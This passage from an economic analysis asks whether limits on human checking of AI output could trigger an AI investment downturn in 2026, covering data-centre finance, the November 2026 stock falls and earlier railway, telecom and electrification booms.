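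Governments can also act more bluntly, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November. On AI more generally, however, Europe has recently postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Amodei's proposal would need an act of Congress. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would also leave developers liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with the new rules. A developer could therefore still be liable for releasing a model too early, even if the model had passed a test.

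### Customers

Companies seldom announce that they have restricted an AI tool, and the best-known examples are old. In 2023 Samsung banned chatbots such as ChatGPT from its work devices after employees pasted confidential code into one. By 2025 Samsung's IT subsidiary had agreed to resell OpenAI's services to Korean businesses. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023 and let it return about four weeks later, after OpenAI changed its privacy practices. Both cases were about leaked or personal data rather than agents acting on their own, and both Samsung and the Italian authority relaxed their restrictions once OpenAI offered better safeguards.

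The Hugging Face incident was a better test of whether a frightening failure drives customers away. Less than two months after disclosing it, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because existing customers were using so much computing capacity, Siddiqui reported. Some customers may have left, but many more were arriving, and OpenAI's revenue from businesses kept growing fast.

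Customers may still be concerned. Many business leaders in the surveys that Trout and colleagues cite had slowed their use of AI for fear of errors, but a company can slow its rollout and still spend twice as much on AI as it did last year. The incident also did little damage to OpenAI's customers, who might react very differently if an agent emptied their bank accounts or deleted their records.

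### Competition and China

Amodei has asked for much longer delays than Anthropic will adopt alone, and the obvious reason is competition. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China rarely exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China, and possibly half of Anthropic's lead over another American developer.

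A joint slowdown would hurt each company less than slowing down alone, but it is hard to arrange. Competitors that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress about this. Amodei suggested that the American government could issue waivers, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). The developers would also have to agree on what to limit and when. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* expresses doubt that they can easily do so, even though Altman has discussed three possible approaches with staff.

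China makes an agreement even harder to reach. The longer American developers waited, the more of their lead they would lose, and Chinese companies have not joined the slowdown. Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can hold China back in other ways, such as tighter controls on chip exports. Those controls would reduce chipmakers' sales, so even a slowdown that preserved America's lead would hurt Nvidia.

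These pressures make short delays by single companies much more likely than a long pause by all of them. Short delays shift revenue between developers and leave most chip orders in place. A pullback big enough to cut the industry's total spending would probably take a government order or an accident much worse than the one in July.

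## From missed revenue to falling investment

Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, and its owner expects it to earn $30 million a year after running costs for five years, until its chips are out of date. Investors count later income for less, because they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the data centre is worth:

30 ÷ 1.1 + 30 ÷ 1.1² + 30 ÷ 1.1³ + 30 ÷ 1.1⁴ + 30 ÷ 1.1⁵ ≈ $114 million

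That is $14 million more than it costs, so the owner builds it. Customers then take a year longer than planned to start buying its computing power, perhaps because they don't have enough people to check more AI output. The chips still go out of date on schedule, so the owner never makes up the $30 million of income missed in the first year. The other four years of income are worth about $86 million, which is less than the data centre cost.

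Losing half of the first year's income would wipe out the expected profit. But if the chips lasted a sixth year, the owner would still receive all five years of income, each a year late, and the data centre would be worth $103 million. Most of the loss therefore comes from the chips ageing during the wait rather than from the income arriving later.

A bottleneck in checking AI output is more likely to reduce a data centre's income than to cut it off entirely for a year. In this example, the owner breaks even if income is about 12% below plan every year, so a smaller shortfall would reduce the owner's profit but not cause a loss.

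Debt makes the owner's position much more fragile, because lenders have to be repaid in full before the owner gets anything.

| Debt ($ million) | Owner's stake as planned | Owner's stake if the first year's income is lost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 86 | −24% |
| 50 | 64 | 36 | −43% |
| 80 | 34 | 6 | −81% |
| 90 | 24 | 0 | −100% |

If the owner borrows $80 million, losing a fifth of the income costs the owner four-fifths of the stake. If the owner borrows $90 million, the lenders lose money too. The owner may run out of cash before then, because repaying $80 million over five years at 7% interest takes about $19.5 million a year, and the data centre earns nothing in the first year. A hyperscaler could pay that from its other businesses, but a company that only rents out AI computing might not be able to.

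### Why orders fall further than revenue

Suppose a cloud company has 100 data centres, of which 20 wear out each year. It expects demand to grow by 50%, so it will need 150 next year and orders 70. If it learns in time that demand will grow by only 20%, it needs 120 and orders 40. Its revenue is 20% below plan, but its orders are 43% below. With no growth at all, it would order only the 20 replacements.

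Economists call this effect the accelerator. It helps explain why suppliers have more to lose from a slowdown than the hyperscalers that buy from them. Chipmakers' sales could fall even while AI revenue was still growing by 20% a year.

In a milder slowdown, chip sales would keep rising, but more slowly. Tim Nyland of Synergy Asset Management told Burton (2026), in *AI bubble fears*, that growth in AI capital spending peaked in the third quarter and that he expected spending to grow more slowly rather than fall. He thought only a complete halt in spending would cause a market crash.

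### Debt that outlasts the chips

The *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which the European Central Bank (ECB) published on 18 November, examines how technology companies pay for the boom. It includes a short study of AI debt, *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026). Hyperscalers have sold more than $200 billion of bonds this year in the American market alone, according to *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026), a report on the Swedish business site Realtid.

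The ECB worries that many of these debts last longer than the chips they pay for. If the owner in the first example borrowed $80 million over eight years at 7%, the yearly payments would fall from $19.5 million to about $13.4 million, which would be easier to meet in a bad first year. But the owner would still owe about $35 million when the chips stopped earning money after five years. To pay it, the owner would need new chips, and probably another loan to buy them.

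Colliander reports that hyperscalers now account for almost 8% of highly rated euro bonds with more than ten years left to run. This is less alarming than it sounds because buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, and the companies can repay the bonds with income from advertising or ordinary cloud services. A lender to a single data centre can't rely on such other income for repayment.

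### Promises that don't count as debt

A hyperscaler can also expand without borrowing by signing a contract to use a data centre that another company will own. The owner borrows against the promised payments. The ECB describes these promises as "debt-like in economic terms", but under American accounting rules the hyperscaler doesn't record a lease as a liability until the data centre goes into use.

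Meta's $27 billion Hyperion project in Louisiana works this way. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the joint venture that built it, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. The bonds were rated A+ and paid 6.58%.

The ECB estimates that eight companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic) had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments by mid-2026. A day before the ECB published its figure, the US Federal Reserve had counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. The two institutions covered different companies and used different methods, so the gap between their totals doesn't mean that commitments have grown.

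The ECB's total is more than five times what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026, but the payments will probably be spread over many years. The total may also count some money twice. If Anthropic commits to renting computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company commits to buying chips to provide it, both commitments can appear in the total even though Anthropic's payments would cover much of the chip purchase.

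The Federal Reserve's count includes two kinds of promise that become more of a burden when AI revenue is lower than expected. Under a take-or-pay contract, a company pays for computing whether or not it has customers for it. Under a residual value guarantee, it promises that an asset will be worth at least a set amount on a set date. If a hyperscaler guarantees that a data centre will be worth $40 million when the lease ends, and it sells for $25 million, the hyperscaler owes the $15 million difference. It would have to pay when many other data centres were probably losing value too.

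The ECB expects that if earnings disappoint, these debts will gradually move onto hyperscalers' balance sheets and worsen their credit ratings. Lichtenberg compares this with Citigroup's decision in December 2007 to take back $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had set up off its books, which it did to prevent forced sales and rating downgrades. Hyperscalers would have more time, because each lease goes onto the balance sheet only when a data centre opens.

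### Suppliers that pay their own customers

Chipmakers often finance the companies that buy their chips. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a cloud company, and the cloud company spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales. The cloud company can then rent out more computing power, and investors in both companies expect more income, even though nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet.

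This is circular financing, which the ECB warns can "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider". If revenues later fall short, the chipmaker also loses more, because it loses both future orders and part of the value of its investment. Nvidia owns stakes in CoreWeave (a company that rents out AI computing), OpenAI and Anthropic.

The cloud companies Alphabet and Amazon also report gains when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value, so a fall in Anthropic's value could reduce their profits even if their customers bought as much as before.

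Circular financing also makes it harder to detect a checking bottleneck. A developer can buy computing power with its supplier's money even if its own customers have stopped ordering more output. In the foreword to the ECB review, vice-president Boris Vujčić writes that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

Nvidia has since said it will be "disciplined and selective" about financing other companies (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). That should make its sales figures more informative, but it could also reduce sales if some customers can't find the money elsewhere.

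### Lenders and funds that sell together

Investors who borrow to buy shares may have to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund has $10 billion of its own money, borrows $20 billion and buys $30 billion of AI shares. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $27 billion and the fund's own money shrinks to $7 billion. If its lenders limit its holdings to three times its own money, it must sell $6 billion of shares to get down to $21 billion. If many funds own the same shares, those sales push prices down again and force more selling.

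The American hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed in July 2026. Colliander reports that its assets shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion after losses on AI investments it had made with borrowed money.

The ECB considers euro-area banks well prepared, since only 2.2% of their loans were in trouble in September, a record low. It is more worried about investment funds, insurers and other non-banks. American technology and AI companies make up 16–26% of these non-banks' shareholdings, and banks increasingly depend on non-banks for funding.

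Lenders have already become more cautious. Hyperscalers now pay more to borrow than other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term debt. The ECB thinks this may mean investors consider the ratings too generous. Borrowing costs have soared for smaller AI cloud companies, according to *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026). Such a company may have to cancel a data centre even if it has customers for it.

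Falling share prices can also reduce spending directly. In late October, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. If its share price fell by 20%, it would have to sell 25% more shares to raise the same amount, which would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Meta could borrow instead, but the fall in its share price could also make lenders more cautious.

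### What investors were counting on

Missed revenue had not set off any of these amplifiers by the time the review came out. Croucher reports that the ECB found hyperscalers' earnings had so far broadly kept pace with expectations. This is a significant problem for the hypothesis, whose second step requires AI use or revenue to fall short of plan. OpenAI's revenue did fall short this autumn, but OpenAI is a customer of the hyperscalers, so the shortfall might reach their accounts only when it renegotiates a contract or fails to pay.

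Investors' expectations for the coming years are much harder to meet. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament, the ECB's president, Lagarde (2026), wrote that analysts expected earnings per share at American technology companies to grow by about 45% a year over the next three to five years. At that rate, earnings would slightly more than triple in three years and rise more than sixfold in five. A company that multiplied its earnings by 2.5 in three years would still fall 18% short of the expected level.

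So investors could be disappointed even without a decline in AI use. Lagarde suggested that a cheaper open-source model, or shortages of energy, chips or grid connections, could make revenue fall short. The letter doesn't mention a shortage of people to check AI output. The ECB review comes closer, warning that markets are vulnerable to disappointing news on the "rate and form of AI adoption". That would include news of stalled deployment, whatever the cause.

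The ECB also warns that the boom could end in overbuilding and losses for creditors even if AI transforms the economy. It cites forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030.

### The falls of November and December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, set a record on 6 October. It then fell in several steps.

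| Date | Nasdaq Composite at close | Below the October record |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | about 27,600 | – |
| 5 November | 24,315 | 12% |
| 13 November | about 25,100 | 9% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 18% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12% |

The levels for 6 October and 13 November are approximate because they come from reported percentage changes.

On Thursday 5 November, the Nasdaq fell by 5.5% and the broader S&P 500 by 4.4%, to 7,353.73. Chipmakers lost the most, with Nvidia down 9.3% and AMD down 17.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2% and 4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

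Prices partly recovered before falling again in the week of 16–20 November. On Friday the 20th, the Nasdaq fell 5.3% and the S&P 500 3.7% to 6,910.39, the Chinese news agency 财联社 reported. Nvidia fell 14% that day, and a leading index of chip shares fell almost 11%.

The Nasdaq then partly recovered. On 4 December it fell again, to 24,187 according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*, but this was still 7% above its level on 20 November.

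News reports differ on several of the November figures:

- **The worst week since when?** 华尔街见闻's *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发* (2026) calls the Nasdaq's week to 20 November the worst since March 2020. A CNN report, KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*, calls it the worst since April 2025. The index lost about 10% both this time and in the first week of April 2025, so the two weeks are almost tied.
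- **Anthropic's closing price on 20 November.** CNN gives $88.30, while Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, gives $88.91. The second figure fits the 8.5% fall that both Bomey and 华尔街见闻 report.
- **Nvidia's total loss.** Estimates range from 46% to 47.5%, because one counts seven full weeks and the other starts from the record on 6 October.

These falls were a correction in share prices but not yet in capital spending, because the four largest spenders' plans for 2026, as of their October results, were still higher than in January.

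### The causes reported at the time

**Limits on data centres.** In the midterm elections of early November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters also backed moratoriums on new data centres. Many reports blamed the fall of 5 November on fears that governments would restrict construction. The pattern of losses fits this explanation, since suppliers of chips and power equipment, which would lose orders if fewer data centres were built, fell further than the hyperscalers. The timing fits less well. On 4 November, the day after the vote, the Dow Jones index of large companies rose by 3%, its best performance after a midterm election since 1982. It lost 3.4% the next day. Investors may have needed a day to work out what the results meant for AI, or something else may have changed their minds.

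**Bond yields.** Ten-year American government bonds paid close to 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates further. Higher rates reduce the present value of future income, and reduce it more the later it arrives. Raising the discount rate from 10% to 11% lowers the value of the data centre in the first example by only 2.5%, because all its income arrives within five years. For a company whose profits grow by 6% a year for ever, the same change cuts the value from 25 times next year's profit to 20 times, a fall of 20%. High yields could help explain why AI shares were vulnerable, but they are a poor explanation for these particular days. On 5 November the ten-year yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84%, and on 20 November investors bought government bonds heavily, which pushes yields down.

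Ma reported that in one week in late October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced a $95 billion share sale. The three deals totalled $160 billion, and investors began to ask whether there was enough money for everyone. After shares fell on 20 November, Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, said that prices were adjusting to slower data-centre construction, scarcer funding and weak growth in technology earnings. He also thought slower spending would make the boom last longer. The market analyst Ed Yardeni had made a similar argument in October, saying that scarcer capital makes companies choose their projects more carefully.

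**The Anthropic share listing.** Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 on 19 November, in the largest listing ever. The shares reached $115.10 that day and closed 17% above the initial price, but on 20 November they dropped as low as $83.05. The weak second day disappointed many investors, who had hoped the listing would revive enthusiasm for AI. A large listing can also lower other share prices, because some investors sell shares they already own to buy the new ones. The ECB expects American listings to raise about $212 billion in 2026, compared with $44 billion in 2025, and notes that waves of listings have often coincided with market peaks.

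**Nvidia's leadership crisis.** Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November during a personal scandal. On 20 November, Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was investigating the company's accounting. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November and the shares soared. In the week to 20 November, Nvidia had lost about $900 billion in value, roughly a fifth of the more than $4 trillion lost by all companies on the Nasdaq. Croucher is right that one company's crisis cannot explain the whole fall, but this one may explain more than a fifth of it because Nvidia invests in so many other AI companies.

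华尔街见闻 also points to forced selling, in which investors close trades that many of them had made at the same time and sell other assets to reduce their debts. Such selling would enlarge a fall that had already started for another reason.

### Did investors mention review, trust or liability?

Bomey, Burton, Croucher and Ma quote eight investors and analysts between them, who talk about spending, borrowing, politics, interest rates and Nvidia. None blames a shortage of reviewers, distrust of AI output or liability for AI errors.

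In the coverage, the closest thing to evidence of a checking bottleneck is doubt about returns. KSL reports that investors once cheered AI spending but are now more serious about demanding evidence that it pays off. A checking bottleneck could cause poor returns, but so could high prices, unfinished reorganisation or a product that customers don't need. In November, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England said weaker public trust could cause trouble later, but he did not name it as a cause of that month's falls.

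Market strategists' silence about checking is not strong evidence that it played no part. They follow prices, interest rates and company results, and few of them know how long contracts wait in a legal department. If customers cut their orders because they couldn't check the AI's output, a strategist would probably hear only that sales growth was slowing.

Nvidia's results are more informative, though they also have limits. The company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and raised its forecast for 2027. Its shares fell anyway, so investors were not reacting to a shortfall in current sales. They may have doubted its leadership, its accounts or how long demand would last. A stall among AI developers' customers would be a reason to doubt future demand, but nobody in these reports describes one.

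### The November fund manager survey

In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers for November 2026, a record net 38% said companies were investing too much in AI, Stringham reports. The net figure is the share who said companies were investing too much minus the share who said they were investing too little.

The survey also found that 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest builders of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. That forecast will be fairly easy to check, because most of these companies will report results twice by May 2027. But an announcement alone would be weak evidence about whether AI is profitable, because late suppliers can also cause a cut, as they did at Microsoft in October.

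These answers are closer to the third step of the hypothesis, in which investors and lenders react, than to the first two. They don't explain why fund managers think companies are overinvesting. A manager worried about unread AI output could have given the same answers as one worried about electricity prices.

### What same-day explanations can show

Journalists have to explain a fall in prices within hours. Most days bring both good and bad news, so they can nearly always find a plausible cause. If the Nasdaq had risen on 20 November, they could just as naturally have credited Nvidia's higher forecast. Michael Monaghan, a partner at Founder ETFs, told Bomey that the market was "selling first and asking questions later".

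Explanations are more convincing when they predict which shares will move and when. Nvidia's rise after the board reinstated Huang is fairly good evidence that the leadership crisis had lowered its share price, because the news was specific to one company and the reaction came the same day. The larger losses at chip and power companies on 5 November are evidence that investors expected less construction, but we can't tell from them whether investors feared new laws, expensive loans or weak demand for AI, because all three would hurt the same suppliers.

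Slow causes are especially likely to be overlooked when share prices fall. A checking bottleneck would build up over months in thousands of companies, with no single announcement to mark it. Share prices would fall when a developer reported weak renewals or cut its forecast, and journalists would attribute the fall to that news. The internet companies whose shares collapsed in 2000 had been losing money for years before investors decided that the losses mattered.

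Investors would need figures on customers' review queues and orders to judge whether limits on checking had lowered prices, but the November reports contain none.

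## What ended earlier technology booms

Better figures don't always protect investors from losses. Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that British newspapers and government reports in the 1840s contained enough statistics to show that the new railways could not earn what their shareholders expected, but most investors never did the arithmetic.

### British railways in the 1840s

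Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. A company needed Parliament's permission for a new line, because it needed the legal power to make landowners sell. Parliament approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. With a few later approvals, the network should have reached almost 12,000 miles, but by 1852 it was only about 60% of that length.

Odlyzko gives three reasons why shareholders earned so little. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30–40% below forecast. The official forecasts had promised a return of about 7%. For a line with a planned cost of £100,000 and a revenue shortfall of 35%, these figures give:

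| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| Yearly revenue | £11,667 | £7,583 |
| Yearly running costs | £4,667 | £3,792 |
| Yearly profit | £7,000 | £3,792 |
| Return | 7.0% | 2.5% |

The revenue shortfall lowered the return about as much as the extra construction cost did. The shortfall alone would have cut the return to 4.6%, and the extra cost alone would have cut it to 4.7%.

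"Traffic takers" made the forecasts by counting the people and goods already moving along a route by road and canal. They usually assumed that passenger numbers would double once the railway opened. The method had worked well in the earlier boom of the 1830s, partly because its errors happened to cancel out. Six lines with forecasts from 1836 were earning 80% of the predicted revenue by 1843, and Odlyzko thinks they came within 5–10% of it by 1845.

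Investors in the 1840s believed that traffic on the earlier railways had far exceeded forecasts. Passenger numbers often had, but most passengers made short journeys and paid low fares. The directors of the Birmingham and Gloucester Railway, for example, boasted about passenger numbers when they opened part of their line, but in 1843 the whole line earned only 60% of its forecast revenue. Investors could make the same mistake about an AI company that reports how many tokens its customers use but not how much they pay.

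Railway shares peaked in July 1845. Interest rates rose that autumn, the harvest was poor, and some of the wildest speculation stopped. An index of share prices fell 64%, from 167.9 to 60.5, by October 1849. The low came after companies had slashed their dividends and the public had learned about the false accounts of George Hudson, the best-known railway promoter.

Railway construction spending kept rising for two years after share prices peaked. It reached about £44 million in 1847, when the government's budget was about £50 million. Companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. Spending can take years to follow share prices down, so the hyperscalers' spending plans provide little reassurance about the share-price falls of autumn 2026.

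Slow adoption contributed to the railway crash. Odlyzko writes that society adopted railways "at its own speed", which was slower than investors expected. Revenue rose from £6 million in 1845 to £15 million in 1852, but share prices and building plans implied revenue of about £60 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, because the £60 million assumed a much larger network than companies built, and Odlyzko thinks investors would have been happy with £30 million.

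Passengers didn't need years to learn how to use a train. The size of the economy was a tighter limit on what railways could earn, because the expected £60 million would have been more than 10% of everything Britain produced. Half a century later, in 1905, British and Irish railways earned £109 million.

Most critics of the boom missed this. They asked where the money to build the lines would come from, and many assumed the lines would be profitable once open. Investors in late 2026 have likewise asked where the money to build data centres will come from.

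### American telecoms and the internet

In 1996 Congress opened American telephone markets to more competition. At about the same time, new optical equipment let each glass fibre carry much more data. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that changes in technology and regulation set off the boom and made demand very hard to forecast, and that the market's forecasts proved highly inaccurate.

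The best-known error was the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Traffic had briefly grown that fast in the mid-1990s, but by 1997 it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, doubling every year multiplies traffic by eight, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by almost 2,000. A company that planned for the faster rate would build far too much capacity, even though its customers were adopting the internet very quickly.

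American businesses' investment in computers, communications equipment and software grew by an average of 24% a year after inflation between 1995 and 2000, then fell by almost 11% in 2001. Telecoms did much worse. Noam (2006) reports that the global industry had built up over $1 trillion in debt, that its capital investment halved and that its shares lost $4 trillion in value. Global Crossing and WorldCom, which owned two of the largest fibre networks, filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

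Telecoms companies were using only a small part of the fibre they had laid, but less of it was wasted than this suggests. Digging a trench costs much more than the fibre, so it made sense to put in spare strands. Noam dates the industry's recovery from 2004. Croucher writes that demand eventually caught up with the networks, but many of the companies that built them did not survive.

The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates from mid-1999, and many internet companies were losing money and needed to keep selling shares. When investors stopped buying, those companies stopped ordering network capacity and equipment. New telecoms companies then struggled to replace their loans. Several companies had also laid fibre along the same routes and cut prices to fill it, which made things worse.

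The telecom boom is a closer parallel to a bottleneck in checking AI output than the railway boom is. In mid-2000 only about 3% of American adults had broadband at home, so most households could not use much of the long-distance capacity. Lawyers would be a similar bottleneck if AI drafted contracts faster than they could read them. But companies could upgrade cable and telephone lines without training anyone to exercise judgement.

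### Why success can lower share prices

Share prices can also rise and fall without anyone having made a mistake. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) uses a mathematical model to show how.

The model begins with a large "old economy" and a new technology that only a few small companies use. Nobody knows how productive the technology is, and the average guess is that it brings no gain. Investors learn about it by watching the small companies' results. After eight years, the old economy either adopts the technology or leaves it to the small companies. Adoption uses up 10% of the old economy's capital and cannot be undone.

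The old economy adopts if the estimated gain in yearly productivity is at least:

−ln(1 − κ) ÷ A + ½ × (γ − 1) × A × σ²

Here κ is the cost of converting, as a share of capital, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. A is roughly the number of years of full benefit that remain, about 18, and σ² is the remaining uncertainty about the gain. With the paper's values (κ = 0.1, γ = 4 and σ² of about 0.0012), the threshold is 3.9 percentage points. Of that, 0.6 points cover the cost of converting and 3.3 compensate for the risk. At the start, the technology has a less than 3% chance of reaching this threshold.

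Good results raise the income that investors expect from the small companies, which pushes share prices up. But as adoption becomes more likely, the technology also becomes riskier to own. While few companies use it, its failure would barely affect an investor who holds many different shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, a failure would hurt all those shares at once, and diversifying no longer helps. Investors then pay less for each share because they require a higher return.

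The following figures are illustrative:

| Stage | Expected payout in ten years | Return required per year | Share price now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies use the technology | $100 | 5% | $61 |
| Early results are good | $130 | 5% | $80 |
| The whole economy is about to adopt it | $150 | 12% | $48 |

The expected payout rises at every stage, yet the price climbs by 30% and then drops by 40%.

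Investors in the model can't profit from knowing this pattern, because they don't know whether adoption will happen. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, and across all of them investors earned the returns they expected. The rise and fall appears in the few histories that end in adoption, which people later call revolutions. In these, the fall takes five years on average, but less than 1.7 years in one case in twenty. The swings are larger when a technology is very uncertain and spreads quickly, and both are true of AI.

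Some evidence from the internet boom fits the model. The Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002. Its beta rose from about 1 to 2 between 1997 and 2002, which means that a 1% move in other American shares went with a 2% move in the Nasdaq, up from 1%. The model predicts this rise as a technology's risk spreads to the whole economy. Between June 1853 and October 1857, American railroad shares fell by 58% and other shares by 34%.

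The railroad data are sparse, though, and a banking panic hit the market in 1857. Pástor and Veronesi also date each adoption partly from the share prices that the model is supposed to explain. They acknowledge that the model doesn't cover investment, so while it offers a reason for shares to fall, it can't explain why companies built so much fibre that some was still unused in 2009.

### What a limit on checking would do in the model

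If companies had to find and train reviewers before they could rely on AI, conversion would cost more. Raising the conversion cost, κ, from 10% to 30% of capital lifts the adoption threshold from 3.9 to 5.2 percentage points and lowers the chance of adoption at the start from almost 3% to about 0.4%.

A smaller chance that the economy adopts the technology can raise the price of the new companies' shares. It makes the technology's failure less likely to hurt the whole economy, so investors accept a lower return. The new companies lose no income, because in the model they earn money by using the technology themselves rather than by selling it. With the paper's values, if the estimated gain is right at the threshold, the new companies' shares are worth about 80% less with adoption than without it.

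AI developers and hyperscalers are in a different position because they sell to the companies that adopt AI. If a limit on checking AI output made wide adoption less likely, their expected income would fall. If the expected payout in the example fell from $130 to $80 while investors still required a 5% return, the share price would drop from $80 to $49, almost the same price as when the technology succeeded. An observer therefore can't tell from a fall in AI shares whether investors expect too little adoption or a great deal.

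Other companies' share prices might help to tell the two explanations apart. With the paper's parameter values, wide adoption lowers share prices in the old economy too, so bad news about adoption should raise them. On 5 November 2026, the Dow Jones index fell sharply along with the Nasdaq. This broad fall fits the model's explanation, that adoption is succeeding, better than it fits fear of stalled adoption. But it also fits worries about interest rates, or about how much of America's economic growth now depends on building data centres.

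### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of a technology whose benefits arrived late. David and Wright (1999) summarise and extend his account in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Factory owners at first used electricity to turn the same shafts, or gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The largest gains came later, when they put a separate motor in each machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a light, single-storey building, and repair one section without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the change from shafts to individual motors to the years between 1880 and 1930.

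The delay arose largely because replacing a working factory full of shafts and belts didn't pay, even when a new electric one would have been better. For about thirty years, American manufacturers' productivity (output relative to the labour and capital they used) grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, as electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to almost 80%. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

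A company that adds AI drafts to its old review process resembles a factory that used an electric motor to turn its old shafts. It may have to redesign the work so that fewer things need a lawyer's attention, the kind of reorganisation the productivity J-curve describes. But better organisation explains only part of the surge of the 1920s. Electricity had also become substantially cheaper in real terms. Industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. These higher wages gave employers more reason to save labour.

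David and Wright describe the three decades before the surge as a "productivity pause", not a crash. Factory owners who delayed converting to electricity kept using steam, and in the early decades many factories that did convert generated their own power. Slow conversion therefore left fewer power stations idle than it would have if utilities had built for every factory in advance.

The electrical industry did have financial crises. General Electric had accepted shares and bonds from local power companies as payment for equipment, and it nearly ran out of cash in the panic of 1893. That arrangement resembles the circular financing of AI, but the cash shortage was set off by a general credit crisis, not by factories' slow conversion to electric power. The largest collapse among power companies came after 1929, when most factory power was already electric and productivity had already risen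 as a result.

Electrification is good evidence that organisational limits can delay returns for decades, but not that such a delay causes a crash by itself. Railway and telecoms investors paid for capacity years before customers needed it, and AI investors are doing the same. A delay like the one in electrification could therefore hurt AI investors much more than it hurt factory owners.

### How AI differs

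| | British railways, 1840s | Telecoms, late 1990s | AI data centres, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life of the assets | Many decades for the routes | Decades for fibre, much less for electronics | About six years for servers, longer for buildings |
| Main source of money | Individual shareholders | Shares and heavy borrowing | Hyperscalers' own cash, with a growing amount of debt |
| Use of capacity near the peak | Existing lines busy, new ones unfinished | Much of the fibre unused | Demand exceeds supply |

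**Asset life.** If customers arrive five years late, a fibre cable that lasts 25 years loses a fifth of its working life, while a server that lasts six years loses five-sixths. Owners of AI chips therefore can't wait for demand the way the buyers of bankrupt fibre networks did. But a glut of chips would clear sooner than a glut of railway lines, which competed for the same passengers for generations. If hyperscalers stopped buying, most of their present servers would wear out or become obsolete within six years.

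**Source of finance.** Odlyzko writes that almost all the money for the railways came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. They usually paid only part of a share's price at first and the rest when the company called for it during construction, so they might have to find more money just as prices were falling. Take-or-pay contracts put hyperscalers under a similar obligation, though their other businesses can help them meet it. Smaller AI cloud companies look more like the telecoms companies that failed.

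**Use of capacity.** Busy data centres are the clearest difference from the telecoms boom. They are weaker evidence against a railway-style crash, because British railways were also busy when investors ordered far too many new lines. Revenue per mile rose by 13.5% between 1843 and 1845. The shortfall appeared only after the new lines opened, and most of the data centres that hyperscalers are now paying for have not opened yet or have only just opened.

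AI investors also have a more modest target than railway investors had. Goldman Sachs's break-even figure of $300 billion a year is roughly 1% of American economic output. British railways already earned more than 1% of Britain's output in 1845, and their investors were counting on ten times as much revenue within about seven years. The AI target will rise if spending keeps growing, but it isn't absurd like the railway target was.

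### How little a few cases can prove

Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, counts the British railway boom of the 1830s as a success for investors, although it had most of the features that people now treat as warning signs. Investors speculated wildly, share prices collapsed, and construction cost about twice the estimates. At the end of 1841 a railway newspaper admitted that almost any other investment would have paid better, but dividends rose over the next few years. Someone comparing AI with British railways could therefore predict a profit or a disaster, depending on the decade they chose.

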